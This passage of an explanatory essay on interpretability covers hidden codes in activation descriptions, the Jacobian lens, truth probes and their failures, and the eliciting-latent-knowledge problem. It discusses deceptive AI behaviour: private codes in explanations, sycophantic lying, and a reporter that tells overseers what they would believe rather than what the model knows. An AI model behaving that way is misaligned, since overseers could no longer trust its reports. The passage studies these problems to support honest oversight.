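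Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own networks. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against a code that uses false statements, because "the text mentions a king" would still be false in French and could still work as a code. Deleting false statements related to the text's topic reduced accuracy more than deleting unrelated ones, though less than deleting true ones, so related falsehoods may carry some of the information.

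A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did, and Chalnev did not take the matching result as evidence that the descriptions were good.

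The score therefore doesn't measure how much of a model's content people could understand. The missing 20 to 40% may be ordinary content, and people might misread some of the rest. The score could also be high when something small but important is missing, because the measure gives most weight to whatever makes activations vary most.

### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens avoids private codes because it doesn't train a second model to write descriptions. Instead, it finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, whether immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started by calculating how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the current word and every later one. They averaged these effects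 over 1,000 pieces of text. The result is a table of numbers, *J*, that converts an activation *h* at the earlier layer into its typical effect at the end of the network. The model's own output step, *W*, then converts this effect into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary:

> scores = *W* × (*J* × *h*, rescaled)

The highest-scoring words serve as a description of the activation. Averaging is essential because an activation might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. The average shows which words the activation tends to make available across many situations.

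When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it counted, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the request or the answer. In other tests, the lens picked out words showing that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

The researchers define the J-space as all combinations of a small number of the directions that the lens associates with words. Most of the model's features are outside it. The basic lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, although extensions can handle some longer phrases. The lens's output is mostly unreadable for roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it is mainly the word the model is about to write.

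According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, the model could still hold a normal conversation, recall simple facts and use correct grammar, but it lost more complex kinds of reasoning. J-space patterns are also smaller than the model's other representations, so they might contribute little to a reconstruction score even though the model needs them for that reasoning.

These results give some support to the human standard. If a model's deliberate reasoning relies mainly on representations that it can put into words, people may be able to follow the most important parts of it. But the lens can only produce words, so it could not have identified a category that has no word. Such a category would be missing from the results or appear as a mixture of the nearest words. And as "lack" shows, even a familiar word may not have its usual meaning in the model.

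### Grasp or imitation?

None of these methods shows that a person has understood a model's concept. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a direct test in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They imagine a model that teaches people its concepts through conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and adjusting the lesson. The learner then classifies new examples, and the researchers compare the answers with the model's:

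> Does the learner's answer for *x* equal *f*(*x*)?

Here *x* is a new example and *f* is the model's concept, which may be familiar, such as "the model would refuse this request", or foreign, such as "neuron 1383 fires". If researchers cannot find out how the model classifies an example, Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the learner improves at a task such as winning chess games. They admit that models often cannot correctly explain their own behavior, and that a deceptive model would be a poor teacher.

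The classification test is a reasonable place to start, because we judge whether a child has learned "dog" in much the same way. It also doesn't require anyone to define or translate the concept.

However, a learner can pass a test with the wrong concept. Suppose someone has learned a rule that agrees with the model's on 95% of cases. They would get full marks on a test of 20 random cases 36% of the time. This is the grue problem again, but now the learner's concept is in doubt as well as the model's. Longer tests would help, but choosing cases on which the most likely rival rules disagree would be better.

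Even perfect predictions may not show understanding. Someone who knows nothing about football's offside rule could predict every offside decision by watching for the assistant referee's flag. To test whether they understand the rule, we could hide the flag. We could also ask them to use the rule, for instance to explain why a striker delayed a run or what would happen if a defender stepped forward. Someone who understands a concept can draw conclusions from it and combine it with other concepts.

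People who have grasped a concept can also recognise mistakes in applying it. If a model's pattern for green responds to a blue cup under yellow light, they should be able to call the response an error. The classification test would mark them wrong for this, because it treats the model's answer as correct by definition. Someone who copies the model's answer has learned to predict the model, which is useful but different from grasping the concept.

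The AlphaZero study tested whether grandmasters could find good moves, not whether they could classify positions by concept. One of them could explain several advantages of AlphaZero's queen move. But a player can find a good move without using the concept that led AlphaZero to it. Researchers could have checked for this by also asking the players which positions belonged together, since the inequalities that define each concept determine the correct grouping. A player who could sort new positions correctly, find the right moves and explain why they worked would have a strong claim to understand the concept.

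### What remains out of reach

Each concept that people learn this way is ruled out as a xeno-representation, but a few successes don't show that people could learn all of a model's concepts. The AlphaZero researchers taught only concepts that another network had already learned, and they assumed that each concept was a single direction in the activations. More complicated concepts could be harder to find and to teach.

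Failure to learn a concept is also inconclusive. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, but they had limited time, and four puzzles are far too few to show that a concept is unlearnable. The teaching may have been poor, or the researchers may have extracted something that was not a single concept. Better evidence would be a pattern that reliably affects a model's behaviour and that other networks learn easily, but that experts cannot learn from examples, conversation or long practice. One place to look would be the later layers of the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, where familiar concepts became harder to read.

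Whether a concept can be learned also depends on who is learning it. After their lessons, four of the world's best players still solved fewer than half of the puzzles. Nearly everyone else would probably find the concepts much harder, so it would be an overstatement to call them easy to grasp.

Expanding human vocabulary also changes the human standard. If it includes only concepts people have already learned, the best interpretation of AlphaZero's network could change when a grandmaster finishes a lesson. Defenders of this standard could instead include every concept people are able to learn, but nobody knows whether a concept is learnable until someone tries to teach it. And if people could learn every category that a model might be using, all of these categories would count as equally simple. Researchers would then have to choose among them by studying what the network computes, as they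 would under the model's own standard.

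## What a truth probe has found

Even a concept everybody has, such as truth, can be hard to identify inside a network. Researchers have trained probes that separate true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. Saying that such a probe detects truth is an interpretation, and others may fit the same data, though people often describe these probes as detecting what the model believes.

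### Fifty statements out of a thousand

Suppose researchers test a probe on 1,000 statements. Of these, 950 are either true and widely believed, such as "Paris is in France", or false and widely disbelieved, such as "Paris is in Peru". The other 50 are popular errors, such as "Bats are blind", and truths that most people reject. A probe that perfectly detects whether a statement is widely believed would get the 950 right and the 50 wrong, so it would score 95% as a truth detector. A probe that detects truth but makes a random mistake on one statement in twenty would also score 95%. Researchers can tell which probe detects truth only from the 50, where the first gets none right and the second gets about 47 or 48.

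Popularity is only one of the rivals.

| What the probe might detect | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Widely believed | "Bats are blind" is false, but many people believe it |
| Likely to appear in text | "Paris is not in Peru" is true, but hardly anyone writes it |
| Endorsed by the speaker | A flat-earther says "The Earth is flat" and means it |
| True and easy to check | The Milky Way has either an even or an odd number of stars, but nobody can check which |

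Researchers tend to leave such cases out of their test sets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training and testing a probe requires settled, unambiguous claims, and that many other properties coincide with truth on such claims. A careful researcher who deleted every disputed statement could easily delete most of the 50. Chalmers adds that researchers can know all the relevant facts in an artificial domain such as Othello, but seldom in realistic ones.

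### Searching by consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without labels, because people can't label what they don't know. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
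2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average for all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no).
4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

> loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

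The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could minimise it by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The loss is 0 when "Yes" gets 1 and "No" gets 0, but also when "Yes" gets 0 and "No" gets 1. Reversing the sign of all the probe's numbers turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*. If the two probabilities add up to 1, this swaps them and the loss stays the same. The search can therefore sort answers into two groups, but it can't identify which group is true. To measure accuracy, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and kept the better one. They also suggested a way to name the groups without labels. If statements A and B fall into different groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false, and the group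 it falls into must be the false one.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In one test, the researchers put absurd answers before the questions, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the search still reached 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the model, so the odd text may have disrupted its answers. The result therefore does not establish that the probe found information that the model had but left out of its answers.

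### Unum and nulla

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why consistency can't determine which way round a set of labels goes. A network uses two concepts with Latin names, *unum* ("one") and *nulla* ("zero"), to classify whether a pictured digit, 0 or 1, is *par* ("even"). When the picture shows a zero, *unum* is active, *nulla* is not, and the network classifies the digit as *par*.

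An English speaker could instead translate *unum* as "zero", *nulla* as "one" and *par* as "even". They could then translate the network's concepts and work out whether the digit is even, or translate the network's conclusion directly. Both routes give the same answer, so the translation is consistent even though it swaps the dictionary meanings of *unum* and *nulla*. This agreement therefore doesn't show whether to follow the dictionary or the swap. Researchers need further information, for instance from a probe that checks which English concept each Latin one matches.

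Truth and falsity can be reversed in a similar way. Suppose we swap the labels "true" and "false", and also read the model's "and" as "or" and its "or" as "and".

| Statement | Ordinary reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | true | false |
| B | false | true |
| "A and B" | false | true, because "and" means "or" |
| "A or B" | true | false, because "or" means "and" |

The reversed reading obeys all the same logical rules, just as scrambling the sprinters' names left every sentence's truth value unchanged. So the test with "A and B" identifies the groups correctly only if "and" means *and*. We can safely assume this of a model that writes English, and one labelled fact, such as that cats are mammals, would identify the groups just as well. But neither method would help separate truth from popular belief, since people also believe that cats are mammals.

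### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss allows many more solutions than the swap. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose it sets *p*(yes) to 1 and *p*(no) to 0 when the question has the feature, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, just as it would be for a probe that always gave the correct answer with certainty.

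They also proved that any probe can be turned into one that gives any answers we choose, without changing the loss. The proof replaces both of the probe's probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* on each question where it gives an unwanted answer. It uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. The probes may not be linear, and training may never find them. To test this in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that also use no labels then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. Instead, many of the probes that contrast-consistent search found identified the added word every time.

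In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, again randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, without giving her answer. Nearly half of the search's probes then gave her wrong answer for company texts, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the correct answer.

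Better methods could probably rule out a random word like "banana", because it has none of the logical structure of a belief. Alice's opinions are harder to rule out, because they can be as consistent as anyone's, and representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text. Farquhar and colleagues also admit that the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt, each "positive" or "negative", were the same, rather than Alice's opinion.

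Probes trained with correct labels did well throughout these experiments. But people wrote the labels, so the labels can't separate what is true from what those people believed was true.

### The trouble with "not"

The best-known probes trained with labels come from Marks and Tegmark. They reported in 2023 that single directions in a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, and that these directions transfer between topics. They also altered activations along such directions to test whether the model would classify statements differently.

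Garg later compared the probes' results with those of classifiers that see only a statement's wording. On most of the test sets, wording alone did little better than guessing, so the probes had found more than surface cues. The probes looked much less impressive when trained on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and tested on "*x* is smaller than *y*". The wording-only classifier scored 0% on this test, presumably because it had learned which numbers tend to come first in true sentences, a rule that is exactly wrong for "smaller". The probe for Llama-2-13B scored 7%, far worse than guessing, apparently because it had found something close to "the first number is bigger". The probe for the larger Llama-2-70B scored 55%.

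In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found the same kind of failure with negation. They tested Burns's method and a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements without negations. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the statements included "not", even when the training included other negated sentences.

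The algebra is the same as for the Othello discs. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Let *a* be +1 when the things named really do go together, as Paris and France do, and −1 when they don't. Then:

> *a* = *t* × *n*

A probe for *a* looks like a perfect truth probe on plain statements, where *a* equals *t*. But it gets every negated statement wrong, because *a* then equals −*t*. For example, it scores "Paris is not in France" as true because Paris and France belong together.

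*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern. It measures success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and perfectly reversed sorting gives 0. Probes trained on plain facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, while those from the middle layers did well. The early probes had very probably found *a*, and the middle ones are much better candidates for *t*.

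The choice of model may matter as well as the choice of layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. The gap between Garg's figures for the two Llama models is consistent with this.

### How far truth probes generalise

Negation is one of many ways to test whether a probe tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of many tasks. Probes for recalling facts worked on one another's questions, but most pairs of probes pointed in different directions and did not transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, did little better than guessing on three other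 sets. Training on several sets at once raised scores considerably for five models. For Qwen2-7B, the gains were 31 and 28 percentage points on two of the sets.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using five types of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. This result does not clearly favour "true" over its rivals, because the fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which no event in the real world makes true. A probe that groups this statement with facts about boiling water may be detecting something like "agrees with the relevant texts".

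Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expected falsehoods, they counted true statements as lies.

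| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, layers 4 to 10 | Negated facts | about 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Three other sets of questions | 0.39 to 0.66 |
| One of the five types of truth | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Statements by a "dishonest person" | The five types of truth | about 0.28 |

The result for the "dishonest person" is hard to explain with any simple label. The probes scored near neither 0 nor 1, whereas a probe for literal truth should score near 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for doing what the user expects should score near 1.

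The experiment can't rule out that the sycophantic model may have changed its mind, as people often do when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with them about mathematics. If it did, it no longer took its first answer to be true, and the truth probe was working properly when it didn't flag the new answer as a lie. Calling the switch a lie assumes that the model still believes its first answer, which is what the probe was supposed to test. But chat training does seem to affect these cases in particular. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before chat training and 0.62 after it.

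Despite these failures, a single probe trained on all the data together did well on everything. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, and that training on one kind of example recovers only a mixture of them. They also found that the usual measure of the angle between two probes is misleading because it gives weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. That measure accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a corrected one accounted for 98%. Some of the earlier evidence that truth directions are unrelated may therefore be an artifact of the usual measure.

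The general probe is not good evidence that researchers have found truth itself, because to do well on every set it has to count a falsehood as honest whenever the user asked for one. The researchers also tried steering a smaller model on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, but steering along a general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

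### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
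- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

Judging a truth probe by its accuracy resembles Davidson's principle of charity, since it means assuming that the model is right about obvious things. Accuracy alone can't show whether the probe tracks truth or popular belief, because popular belief is also right about obvious things.

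Coherence rules out *a*, which fails when a sentence contains "not". It also rules out "true and easy to check", which would give low scores to both the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and the claim that it has an odd number. Popularity can also be incoherent. If 60 people in 100 believe A and 60 believe B, as few as 20 may believe both, so A and B can each be popular while "A and B" is not. But coherence can't rule out the opinions of one sensible person or of a good encyclopaedia.

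*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) used three truth classifiers to test whether models believe they are conscious. For some questions, two of the classifiers gave both a statement and its negation a probability below 0.5 of being true. The models may have had no view, which a probe with only the classes "true" and "false" cannot record. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes.

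Uniformity excludes labels that change with the subject, such as "true for cities, popular for numbers". Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly for a practical reason: people would struggle to use a representation that they had to find again for every subject. However, popularity and likelihood also apply to every subject, so uniformity doesn't exclude them.

Use is the most promising of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy walk: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model choose the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief. Popularity could still explain the result, because a model might recommend whatever most people think works. A sharper test would ask the model to forecast how people will answer a survey about one of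 the 50 statements, and separately to make a plan that succeeds only if the statement is true. Altering the state should change only the plan if the state represents truth, and only the forecast if it represents popularity.

Such tests are difficult because, as Herrmann and Levinstein stress, nobody knows how a model combines its beliefs with everything else it computes. A truthful model and a deceptive one would use the same belief in different ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use only a model's answers, not its internals. They infer a single degree of belief from some of the answers and find that, for highly capable models, it helps predict responses to new prompts. This supports saying that such models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that a probe has found them.

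Researchers can also directly test rival explanations of what a truth probe detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looked at false statements that people believed in some past era. The direction that separates these from statements that were false even by the era's standards was almost at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth probe probably doesn't detect whether a statement was believed at the time, though angles are an imperfect guide. The paper still warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

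### What each standard would say

If the world sets the standard, "true" has an advantage over "widely believed" because it takes far less to define in terms of physics. Whether "Paris is in France" is true depends on where Paris is, while whether people believe it also depends on the states of millions of brains. A probe that accepts "Bats are blind" would then be detecting truth but making a mistake about bats, just as people who called whales "fish" were mistaken about whales. With enough such mistakes, though, "true" would fit the probe's results so poorly that its shorter definition would no longer give it the advantage. Defining truth in general would also be circular here, because it requires an account of what statements mean.

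The human standard barely separates the main candidates, "true", "popular" and "likely", because all three are everyday words. It excludes patchwork labels and letter-counting, but it gives no reason to prefer "true" except that people hoped to find truth. An auditor could make the same mistake here as with the loan model's "debt".

Interpreting representations by the model's own concepts gives different results in different layers. In the early layers of the model that failed on negated facts, *a* is apparently the simple category, and the network has not yet computed truth from it. In the middle layers, truth is a good candidate for a simple category. But if Ying and colleagues are right that the model relies on the specific directions, a general truth probe may have found a sum of several of the model's own concepts, which we group together as "true".

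Under a standard based on rational use, the right label for a state depends on how the model uses it. If a model relies on the state to open files, book trains and choose umbrellas, its behaviour makes most sense if the state represents what is true. If the state only helps the model continue other people's sentences, "likely to be written" explains everything it does. Cappelen and Dever would choose the label that gives people the most knowledge. For the popularity detector, that label is "widely believed", which is correct for all 1,000 statements, while anyone who reads its output as "true" will be wrong about 50 of them.

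## Honest answers when categories differ

People can use an atlas to check whether a truth probe is right about "Paris is in France". The choice of interpretation matters more when a model has information that people lack, because they then have to rely on its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a story about a vault.

### The diamond and the glass copy

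An AI system protects a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. Its core is a predictor, a network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose forecast looks good.

Some actions would lead to a video that looks good but a bad result. For example, they might let a thief swap the diamond for a perfect glass copy. To forecast such videos reliably, the predictor has to take the swap into account, so unlike the people watching the video, it has the information that the diamond is gone.

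Christiano and colleagues try to extract this information by adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. They hope it will become a direct translator, which works out from the predictor's states where the diamond is and reports this in human terms. But it might become a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If the thief has left a glass copy, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

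Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training doesn't favor the translator. If the trainers make predictable mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it repeats them. Trainers could stage some hidden thefts and label them correctly, but this would cover only tricks that people can think of, and an advanced system might exploit physics that nobody understands.

The simulator's "yes" is false. It is also dishonest if the predictor's states represent the diamond as gone, and whether they do depends on how we interpret them.

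### Two world models and one video

We can state the problem more exactly by giving the person and the AI a world model each. The person's model has four parts:

- *S* is the set of possible histories of the world, described in human categories such as "diamond" and "thief".
- *P* gives the probability of each history.
- *Ω* is the set of possible videos.
- *O* gives the video that each history would produce.

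The AI has its own histories *S*′, probabilities *P*′ and video function *O*′. Its histories might describe the positions of particles, for example. The two models have only the set of videos in common. Let *c* be the correct translation of the AI's histories into the person's. Given a video *ω*, the two reporters work as follows:

The direct translator finds the probable AI histories, *P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = *ω*), translates them with *c*, and then answers. The human simulator finds the probable human histories, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*), and then answers.

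The simulator in effect uses a different translation, *c*\*. It takes an AI history, works out what video that history would produce, and finds the human histories that would produce the same video:

> *c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′))

Suppose that before watching the video, a person gives a probability of 98% to the diamond being safe, 1% to an obvious theft and 1% to a theft that leaves a perfect copy. The video shows a diamond, which rules out the obvious theft, so the person is now 98/99, or about 99%, sure that the diamond is safe. *c*\* gives this 99% for both the AI history with the diamond and the one with the copy. The AI's model distinguishes the two histories, but the translation loses the difference because it passes through the video, where they are identical.

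Training may still favour *c*\*, because it can be the simpler of the two. A reporter that uses *c*\* needs only the person's world model, which stays the same size however advanced the AI becomes. A reporter that uses *c* has to translate between human categories and the AI's, and the further apart they are, the longer the translation may be. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields. Their worry is less serious if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, since *c* would then be short.

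They considered several training penalties that might favour the translator but found a possible way around each. One idea was to penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation to answer. A simulator needs the finished video, whereas a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But suppose a thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still uncertain. A reporter can therefore finish before an honest one by answering "yes" as soon as it can tell that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is.

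Another clue is that *c*\* is erratic. If the glass copy had a visible crack, *c*\* would translate the AI's history as a theft, but without the crack it translates nearly the same history as a safe diamond. A correct translation would not jump like this. However, to use this clue, researchers have to know which of the AI's histories are similar, and similarity, like simplicity, depends on a choice of units.

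The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues had written their report, ran a contest for solutions to the problem in early 2022. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the centre's *ELK prize results*. Most proposals explored approaches the centre had already considered.

### What feedback can guarantee

The contest's entrants were looking for a training method that would reliably produce an honest reporter. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that one large class of methods cannot guarantee this. They imagine an AI that reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun shone, which the measurements don't record. They define its answers as follows:

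An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the AI's own model, given what the AI has observed.

If the AI's model gives sunshine a probability of 70%, "It was sunny" is honest even if the day was cloudy. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable AI's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This might suggest that rewarding true answers would make an AI honest.

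But the people who give the rewards can judge answers only by what they observe. If they make mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will simulate these people. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a method that selects only for performance may still produce a simulator. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that favour some high-performing AIs over others, for instance by examining their internal states. It is a strong reason not to conclude from good answers in training that an AI is honest, but interpretability might still help to select an honest one.

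The proofs assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that honesty may be hard even to define without this assumption. They ask what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model. Their definition doesn't identify one, because the AI has no probabilities for such a variable.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, then eliciting the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. An ideal evaluator would presumably notice the glass copy. But if the evaluator still thinks in human categories, this method may uncover hidden facts without revealing distinctions that people have no words for.

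### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

Some alignment researchers argue that even a reporter guaranteed to always translate the predictor's states, and never simulate a person, could learn the wrong dictionary. The only feedback comes from the human teacher, so training favours whichever dictionary makes the greatest number of the teacher's answers true.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the predictor has two internal patterns, A and B.

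| Situation | Pattern A | Pattern B | Teacher's answer to "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | On | On | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Off | Off | No |
| Theft with a glass copy | Off | On | Yes |

The teacher is right in two of the three situations if the dictionary matches "The diamond is there" with pattern A, and in all three if it matches the sentence with pattern B. A reporter with the second dictionary reads the predictor's state correctly and reports it faithfully according to that dictionary, but gives the same answers as a human simulator.

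A large network has far more than two patterns, so many more dictionaries are possible. In the extreme case, a reporter could work out what the teacher would say and then construct a dictionary that makes that answer true. If the answers are consistent and the network has enough distinct states, such a dictionary exists, for the same reason that Williams could interpret people's words as being about numbers. Training might select this deviant interpretation because it fits the feedback best, so this could be a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

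Honesty is therefore always relative to an interpretation. To call the reporter dishonest about the glass copy, we have to claim that pattern B doesn't represent the diamond. Causal evidence supports this claim, because B is on when the diamond is gone, and altering A would presumably change the predictor's forecast of what happens when the thief tries to sell the diamond. But researchers can collect such evidence only if they know of some thefts that the teacher missed. Otherwise, both dictionaries fit everything the researchers have seen, and they need a standard of naturalness to choose between them.

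One suggestion is to train the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, who study what each pattern does instead of just comparing it with a teacher's answers. The experts could also study how a pattern developed during training. If it first appeared when the network began training on pictures of cats, that is some evidence that it represents cats. The reporter would copy the experts' mistakes too, but it would at least learn from evidence about the network.

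### Is the jade still there?

A correct dictionary can still produce an answer that leaves out what matters most. Suppose the vault holds a lump of jade in 1763, a century before people discover that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, the mineral its owners would care about if they knew the difference. The AI's model distinguishes the two and predicts that a certain operation will turn the lump into nephrite. The owners ask, "Is the lump of jade still in the vault?"

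A direct translator answers "Yes". Both minerals count as jade in 1763, so the answer seems true and matches what the model represents. But the owners have lost what they would most want to keep, and they don't have the words to ask a better question.

Teaching them the difference would be best. Failing that, the reporter could answer "Yes" and add that the answer leaves out details beyond their current understanding. It could decide when to add this warning by checking whether the answer stays true however people might later refine their concept. Here are three possible refinements that all count the original lump as jade. True is 1 and false is 0.

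| What "jade" might come to mean | If nobody alters the lump | If it becomes nephrite |
|---|---|---|
| Jadeite only | 1 | 0 |
| Jadeite or nephrite | 1 | 1 |
| Any hard stone that people carve as jade | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.67 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.22 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the last column it is (0.67² + 0.33² + 0.33²)/3, or about 0.22. If the reporter warns people whenever the variance is above 0.1, it will warn them about the nephrite but not about the unaltered lump.

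Whether the reporter gives a warning depends on which refinements are on the list. If the list included "nephrite only", the reporter would give a warning even when nothing had happened, because the lump would never have been jade in that sense. If the list had ten refinements and only "jadeite only" made the answer false, the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so there would be no warning. If the list included refinements such as "jade until next March, glass afterwards", almost any answer could trigger a warning. The reporter needs a standard for which refinements are natural. Weighting each refinement by how likely people are to adopt it would help, but it would make future human concepts the standard.

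Warnings also become less useful as models improve. If a model's plans nearly always involve distinctions people lack, nearly every answer will come with a warning. People would then have to either trust plans they can't assess or restrict the model to plans they understand, which would give up much of its advantage.

A reporter has to use words as its listeners understand them, even when its own categories are more refined. Suppose people keep a bottle of moonshine in the vault and, having no separate word for it, call it "a bottle of water". A thief swaps it for a bottle of real water. When the owners ask whether there is still a bottle of water in the vault, a reporter that uses "water" only for H₂O answers "Yes". This is true in the reporter's vocabulary, but the owners will take it to mean that their bottle is safe. If the thief had never come, the same reporter would have answered "No",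 and the owners would have thought someone had stolen their bottle.

### Mirror-image dogs

The reporter also has to apply human words to situations that nobody has considered. Some alignment researchers argue that it can't do this safely without knowing what people value. They imagine a training method that produces a reporter which never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and which correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not label themselves. We can add that case to the training data and run the method again. If the method always works, this process will stop only when the reporter can answer every case, however strange.

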